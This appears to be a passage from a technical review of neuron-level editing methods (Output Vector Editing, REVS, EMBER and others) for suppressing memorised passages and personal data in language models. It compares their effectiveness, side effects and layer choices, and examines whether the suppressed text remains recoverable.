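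To edit a neuron, the method computes its vocabulary projection, replaces the target token's value with −10 and converts the result back into an output vector. The conversion uses a pseudoinverse, which gives the closest available vector when no exact one exists. The method then checks where the token ranks in the new projection. If the token still ranks too high, it multiplies the value by 1.3 and tries again. If the token has fallen too far, it multiplies by 0.8 instead. In GPT-J, the aim was a rank of around 37,500 out of 50,400.

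If we ignore normalisation, each round of REVS is the same least-squares update that Hakimi and colleagues use. They make one update of a preset strength, whereas REVS repeats the update until the token reaches the desired rank. A low c should therefore slow REVS down but not stop it. This may be why the rarest tokens were the best targets for REVS in tests on email addresses, but the worst for Output Vector Editing.

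On Llama-3-8B, REVS hid email addresses better than six other methods, on a score that also counted harm to other memorised addresses. The model still reproduced 66 per cent of the email addresses it was supposed to keep, but only 31 per cent of the web addresses.

Ashuach and colleagues also tried zeroing neurons in GPT-J. Zeroing five hid most of the targeted addresses well, but the model could no longer reproduce any of the others. The REVS scores in that comparison are identical to a row of extraction results elsewhere in the paper, so they are probably a copying error. In the main results for the same model and data, REVS still did far better than zeroing, preserving 69 per cent of the other addresses.

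### Results on OLMo-7B

Hakimi and colleagues generated 21 outputs to try to recover each of the 634 passages: one from greedy decoding, five from beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once, and 15 from random sampling. A passage counted as recoverable if any output reached the BLEU threshold. For the same tokens in other texts, the last column of the table gives the share of correct predictions that the edit spoiled. All figures except the number of updates are percentages.

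| Method | Updates per passage | Reproduced under greedy decoding | Recoverable in 21 attempts | Same-token predictions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output Vector Editing, one position | 2.8 | 41.01 | 63.56 | 7.11 |
| Output Vector Editing, budget of 5 | 5.0 | 14.51 | 24.45 | 19.31 |
| Output Vector Editing, budget of 20 | 19.4 | 1.10 | 2.05 | 53.34 |
| REVS | 376.0 | 12.62 | 32.02 | 4.06 |
| Zeroing the neurons chosen with a budget of 5 | 5.0 | 49.84 | 71.92 | 4.65 |

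With a budget of five, Output Vector Editing left fewer passages recoverable than REVS did and used about 75 times fewer updates. The advantage seems to come from choosing good positions rather than from a better update. REVS edited only the first suitable position, and it left half as many passages recoverable there as Output Vector Editing did.

The comparison also favours the newer method in some ways. Hakimi and colleagues developed it using 240 of the 634 passages. They ran REVS with settings designed for GPT-J and with one target token per passage instead of two.

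The number of updates is also a poor measure of how much a method changes the model. After 100 passages, Output Vector Editing with a budget of five had changed the weights about four times as much in total as REVS had (13.78 against 3.27).

The zeroing result is the most informative about storage. Zeroing the same neurons as the edit with a budget of five left 71.92 per cent of passages recoverable, compared with 24.45 per cent after the edit. For at least 47 per cent of the passages, the model could still produce the text without these neurons' contributions, but not when the neurons pushed against it. The rest of the model must still have supplied enough information to produce those passages, so these neurons weren't the only source of the text, even if other parts compensated for their absence, as they often do after ablation.

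### Damage to the same words in other texts

An edit changes how a neuron affects a token in any passage, so it can also disrupt correct predictions in other texts. To measure this side effect, Hakimi and colleagues collected other texts in which the unedited model correctly predicted one of the targeted tokens. With a budget of five, about one in five of these predictions became wrong, and with a budget of 20, more than half did.

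In one of the worst cases, a text about the law firm Mishcon de Reya stopped after "Mishcon". The original model gave "de" a probability of 0.93 of coming next. After an edit for an unrelated passage, that probability was almost zero.

With a budget of five, the edit changed accuracy on three standard benchmarks by less than 0.4 percentage points, presumably because few questions depended on the edited tokens. Zeroing the same neurons spoiled far fewer same-token predictions than the edit did, but disturbed the model's predictions on random text about three times as much. We would expect this because zeroing removes everything a neuron does, while the edit concentrates its effect on one token.

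Those figures are for one passage at a time, with the original weights restored before each new edit. Anyone using the method in practice would probably want to suppress many passages in the same model. When Hakimi and colleagues kept the edits and added more, the model held up fairly well for 50 passages and then often deteriorated badly. The table shows the average rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text, from a starting value of 16.59, over three different orderings of the same 100 passages:

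| Method | After 50 passages | After 100 passages | Range after 100 | Recoverable after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output Vector Editing, budget of 5 | 1.30 | 52.88 | 1.51 to 107.65 | 3.7% |
| Output Vector Editing, budget of 20 | 3.21 | 255.17 | 8.14 to 747.42 | 0.3% |
| REVS | 0.98 | 2.10 | 1.24 to 2.60 | 26.0% |

The wide ranges show that the results depend heavily on the order of the edits. In the worst run, perplexity reached 764. A model in that state reproduces no memorised passages because it can hardly predict text, so the very low recovery rates after 100 edits are weak evidence of the method's precision.

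### Other models

The advantage over REVS didn't hold for the three other models Hakimi and colleagues tested. The last three columns give the percentage of passages still recoverable. The values of c for all tokens in a vocabulary add up to the number of hidden dimensions, so the average c is that number divided by the vocabulary size.

| Model | Average c | Output Vector Editing, budget of 5 | Output Vector Editing, budget of 20 | REVS |
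|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.08 | 24.45 | 2.05 | 32.02 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.13 | 57.67 | 18.00 | 14.00 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.04 | 90.24 | 84.39 | 36.10 |
| SmolLM-360M | 0.02 | 72.67 | 65.33 | 14.00 |

Small models tend to have fewer hidden dimensions for a vocabulary of similar size. In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-360M, the average c is below 0.048, the point at which an update at strength 20 starts to reverse a neuron's push. For a typical token in these models, the edit would only weaken that push. This is a plausible reason for the poor results, and it would also explain why REVS, which keeps editing until the token's rank has dropped, did much better. It can't be the whole explanation, since SmolLM-360M has a lower average than OLMo-1B but fewer recoverable passages. Hakimi and colleagues don't report c for the tokens they edited in these models. Repeating the edits at a higher strength in the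 smaller models would be an easy test.

On Llama2-7B, the lower figure for REVS is misleading. REVS more than doubled the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, while Output Vector Editing left it almost unchanged. This is probably because the REVS settings used ranks of up to 45,000, and Llama 2's vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens. With ranks scaled to the vocabulary, REVS left 21.33 per cent of passages recoverable and still raised perplexity by about 75 per cent.

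### Why most updates fall in the last eight layers

In OLMo-7B, Output Vector Editing made between 84 and 91 per cent of its updates in the last eight of the 32 layers, depending on the version. With a budget of five, it made 44 per cent in the final layer alone. REVS made 48 per cent of its updates in the last eight layers. An even spread would put 25 per cent there, so both methods made more of their updates in late layers than an even spread would, Output Vector Editing much more so. The model and passages were the same, so the location of the edits must depend heavily on the method.

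The layer score builds in much of this preference, because it measures how strongly an MLP's output favours the target when decoded directly with the unembedding matrix. As in the earlier three-coordinate example, an early layer can write information about the next word in a form that this matrix doesn't decode. That layer would score zero, while a later layer that only converted the information into a decodable form would score highly. Lombardo and colleagues found that predictions in OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 mostly take a form that the unembedding matrix can decode only in the last fifth or so of the layers. If the original OLMo-7B is similar, a score of this kind will rarely pick an early layer.

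The other steps add to the effect. The filter keeps a neuron only if the target is near the top or bottom of its vocabulary projection, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) links such direct promotion and suppression of words to late MLPs. The method also edits the highest-scoring layers first, until it reaches its edit limit. REVS also uses the unembedding matrix to read layers, but it edits every layer where the token ranks above a fixed threshold, so its updates cover more layers.

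Some of the selected neurons may never have supported the passage. According to *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), neurons that suppress particular words are most common in the final layers of all the models it covers. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) analysed the weights of 12 models, including an OLMo-7B, and found that neurons in early-to-middle layers tended to add more of whatever they detected, while those in late layers tended more towards removing it. The filter accepts neurons that lower the target as well as those that raise it. The edit makes a neuron that already lowers the target do so more strongly, which can block a passage without changing anything that helped to produce it.

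In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) edit the MLPs in every layer rather than choosing particular layers. For each layer, they add up the MLP outputs up to that layer and measure how far the sum extends in the direction of the final hidden state. Layers with a larger measure get a larger share of the edit. Because the sum tends to grow with depth, later layers tend to get larger shares. If all 28 layers of GPT-J contributed equally to the sum, the last seven would still get 43 per cent of the edit. The method greatly reduced leaks of personal information in GPT-J and two GPT-Neo models, so an edit can work without being concentrated in a few late layers.

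Hakimi and colleagues ran a control in which they edited randomly chosen neurons, and nearly every passage remained recoverable. This shows that the choice of neuron matters within a layer, but not that the choice of layer matters, because the random neurons came from the layers the method had already selected. A better test would restrict the edits to each part of the network in turn, keep the total change in the weights the same, and compare how many passages can still be recovered and how much the model is damaged.

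Even then, the best layer to edit might not be the one where the model stores the text. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that researchers could change a fact by editing layers other than those where a standard tracing method had located it, and that the tracing results did not predict which layer would be best to edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found something similar for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They trained an edit restricted to 16 attention heads chosen by a probe, and it worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads. Edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well, and so did editing a single head, for five of the 24 heads they tried.

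### When the output is blocked but the information remains

How well an edit seems to work depends on how many attempts are made to recover the text. Under greedy decoding, REVS looks slightly better than Output Vector Editing with a budget of five, but after 21 attempts it looks worse. When Hakimi and colleagues increased the number of attempts to 76 on a subset of 100 passages, the share of passages that could be recovered rose from 28 to 42 per cent for REVS and from 25 to 29 per cent for Output Vector Editing.

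Another version of the edit promotes the end-of-text token. On a passage from *Paradise Lost*, the edited model stopped immediately under greedy decoding, but beam search recovered all 20 tokens exactly.

All these attempts used the original prompt. Altered prompts had recovered more of the text that earlier weight edits suppressed, and might do the same here. An edited neuron suppresses the target only when it fires, and it may fire less on a different prompt.

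Ashuach and colleagues also looked for the hidden tokens inside the model by applying the logit lens at every layer. They counted a token as exposed if it ranked among the top or bottom 100. REVS did well on this test, but the test measures nearly the same thing that REVS changes, a token's rank in vocabulary projections, so it would miss information in any other form. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't use probes, which can still identify memorised text after other unlearning methods have suppressed it.

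A simple intervention on hidden states can block the recall of a passage using little information about it. Hakimi and colleagues averaged the hidden states from 240 of their prompts, subtracted the average for ordinary Wikipedia passages, and steered the model away from the resulting direction while it generated text. This left only 28.39 per cent of the 634 passages recoverable, although it harmed ordinary predictions more than the weight edits did. One direction can't contain the words of hundreds of passages, so the model must still have held most of that information.

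Research on facts suggests the same thing. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) trained a short sequence of input vectors that, without changing the edited weights, restored a model's original answers for 80 per cent of edited facts not used in that training. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared edits to different parts of three models. Choosing parts by their effect on the output tended to select those that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Editing the earlier MLPs that look up the fact made the fact harder to recover through multiple-choice questions or further training. Output Vector Editing also chooses parts by their effect on the output, so it may have the same weakness.

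Information can remain even further from the output, in the vectors that represent the input tokens. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tried to erase whole concepts, such as Harry Potter, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their method, EMBER, splits token embeddings into directions that small groups of tokens share. It finds the directions that appear mainly in the embeddings of words related to the concept and subtracts them from those embeddings. In Llama, this changed the embeddings of at most 174 tokens per concept. After such an edit, Gemma could still answer a question about Prince Harry but could no longer identify Harry Potter.

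The researchers added EMBER to methods that edit only MLPs, then trained each edited model on a few paragraphs about the erased concept. The table gives Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions after this retraining, where guessing would score 25 per cent and the original model scored 84.4:

| Erasure method | MLP edit only | With EMBER |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (disrupts hidden states) | 70% | 47% |
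| CRISP (suppresses selected features) | 76% | 52% |

An MLP edit can therefore make a model fail questions about a concept while leaving it able to relearn the concept quickly, and the unedited embeddings seem to help it relearn. The embeddings may not have stored the missing knowledge, though, because changing them also makes it harder for the model to recognise the words in the questions and retraining text, which would slow relearning wherever the knowledge was stored. Some of the regained accuracy may also be new learning from the retraining text.

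The result applies only partly to memorised passages. A concept such as Harry Potter has its own vocabulary, such as "Hogwarts", but a passage can consist entirely of ordinary words, and their embeddings can't record their order in the passage. Suslik and colleagues also did not edit the unembedding matrix, because even small changes to it badly damaged the models' writing. The models use that matrix to produce all text, so it is a poor place to remove a single text.

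Retraining would also be a useful test of late-neuron edits. Guo and colleagues retrained their models on half of the edited facts and checked whether the other half came back. The same could be done with the 634 passages. If training on some of the suppressed passages restored the others, the edits must have left most of the text in the model.
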